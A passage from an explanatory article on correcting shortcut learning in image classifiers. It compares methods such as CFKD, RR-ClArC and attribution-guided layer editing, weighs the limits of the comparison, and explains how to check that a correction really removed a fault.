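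In practice, developers seldom know which images contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender also tried to identify them with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine variants, and even then they usually had to draw the clusters by hand. On the smiling faces with two small groups, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a group of 10, and only a fifth of the 30 belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles was 68.8 percent, lower than with no correction. On some tissue images, SpRAy grouped the maps by a black bar instead of the hospital's colours. The bar appeared only on images of healthy tissue, so it may have been another shortcut.

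### How far to trust the comparison

The design gives CFKD an important advantage because Delzer and Bender replaced the human teacher with an oracle, a network they had trained on data with four equal groups. The other methods had no access to such data, and a developer who had it could use the oracle as the classifier. The other methods also had an advantage, since they received correct group labels. The results don't show how well CFKD would work with a real pathologist. Bender and colleagues did test CFKD with a human, but only on the artificial squares and with a weaker shortcut.

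Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage. Except on the follicles, it retrained the last layer on just 32 images, eight from each group. The network had already seen all of these images during its original training and in most cases classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. The method's developers recommend using new images. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 372 images. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from the start rather than correcting a finished one.

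The validation sets were also tiny. Apart from the follicles, each small group had only two validation images, so a single image could change the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. This makes it risky to try many settings and keep the best. If 50 versions of a network guessed at random on the four images from two small groups, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one got all four right. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC depended heavily on such searches, while CFKD used feedback accuracy to choose when to stop training.

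Despite its title, the study is not an independent replication of CFKD, because both authors had worked on the 2025 paper and five of the nine CFKD results are identical to results in that paper. The comparison provides good evidence that generating new images can help when a group has few images, but an independent team would need to repeat it with human teachers.

### Editing the weights of one layer

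Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use attributions to decide which layer to edit. Their method, published in March, starts with an image that contains the shortcut and a cleaned copy. It applies integrated gradients to each layer, with the image containing the shortcut as the baseline. By completeness, every layer's attributions add up to the same difference in output, so the layers are comparable. The method selects the layer where an edit should reduce this difference most, and changes its weights W to

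W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Here k is the layer's input for the image with the shortcut, and the method chooses Λ so that the layer's output matches its output for the cleaned copy. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the new input and the inputs whose outputs the edit should preserve. After each edit, the method selects a layer again, stopping when the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

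In the tag example, the ReLU unit has the weights (−1, −1). Suppose the developer has a tagged X-ray of a healthy patient, (0,1), and a copy without the tag. If C covers (0,1) and (1,1), then C⁻¹k = (−1, 1), and the edit changes the weights to (−2, 0). The sum entering the ReLU at (1,1) stays the same, but the tag now has no effect, so the network classifies all four kinds of patient correctly.

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of planted fault. The first is a trigger, a pattern that makes the network assign almost any image to one chosen class. Its success rate is the share of images for which this works. The second is a patch that appeared on at least half of one class's training images. For this fault, the table shows how many percentage points more accurate the network was on that class's images with the patch than without it.

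| Correction and number of cleaned images | Trigger success, CIFAR-10 | Trigger success, ImageNet | Patch advantage, CIFAR-10 | Patch advantage, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 87.24% | 5.58 | 10.41 |
| Ordinary further training, 20 | 13.22% | 21.86% | 10.65 | 10.41 |
| P-ClArC, 20 | 6.21% | 8.09% | 0.23 | 2.59 |
| Editing, 1 | 1.34% | 1.61% | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Editing, 20 | 0.26% | 0.12% | 0.12 | 2.08 |

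With 20 cleaned images, editing lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.21 points in these tests. P-ClArC's small patch advantage is misleading because its accuracy on the affected class fell to about 17 percent on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent on ImageNet, with or without the patch.

They also corrected a skin-cancer classifier that relied on coloured patches found only on images of benign lesions. Before editing, it was 87.5 percent accurate on images with patches and 61.5 percent on images without them. Editing with ten cleaned images changed these accuracies to 62.5 and 61.0 percent. The edit nearly removed the advantage of the patches but did not make the network better at recognising lesions. Editing also requires the developer to know the shortcut and be able to remove it from an image, which is difficult for a shortcut such as gender.

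### Checking the corrected network

A better-looking attribution map does not show that the correction worked. Researchers can make a network's maps show almost anything without changing its predictions. Anders, Weber and colleagues conclude that training with a penalty on explanations cannot guarantee that the network uses its input features correctly. Training may satisfy the penalty by changing the slopes and leaving the fault in place. Consider the score

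2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.25) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.75).

A network can output 0 at (0,0) and 1 at the other three inputs, like the faulty network in the tag example, but have a gradient of (0,0) at all four inputs. Its gradient penalty is then zero and every saliency map is blank. Integrated gradients would still give the tag 0.5 at (1,1), so a map from a method that training did not penalise is better evidence.

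An attribution map can also improve when the network had no fault to correct. Yang and colleagues report that editing reduced the attribution to the meaningless pattern in BlockMNIST from 3.60 to 2.42 on their measure. But Shah and colleagues had found that blanking out this pattern changed almost no predictions, so the original network hardly relied on it.

Changing only the shortcut and comparing the scores shows whether the fault is gone. For the network with the blank maps, adding the tag to a healthy patient's X-ray raises the score from 0 to 1. An average change near zero does not show that the fault is gone, because increases for some images may cancel decreases for others. Under the definition that Chen, Weissl and Stocco use, a large difference for even one pair of inputs makes an irrelevant feature spurious.

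The developer should test the correction on images that played no part in it and vary the shortcut's form. Yang and colleagues edited a network using a trigger in the bottom right corner, then tested the trigger in three other positions. In those positions, the trigger's success rate fell from more than 99 percent to about 9 percent, so the correction carried over, though not completely.

Accuracy also needs checking in each group, because a network can still do badly on one group when its average accuracy has improved or held steady. On the smiling faces with two small groups, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 51.3 to 79.6 percent, but accuracy in the worst group was only 51.2 percent, about the same as guessing. On the hospital data with one small group, the average stayed at 75.4 percent while accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent.
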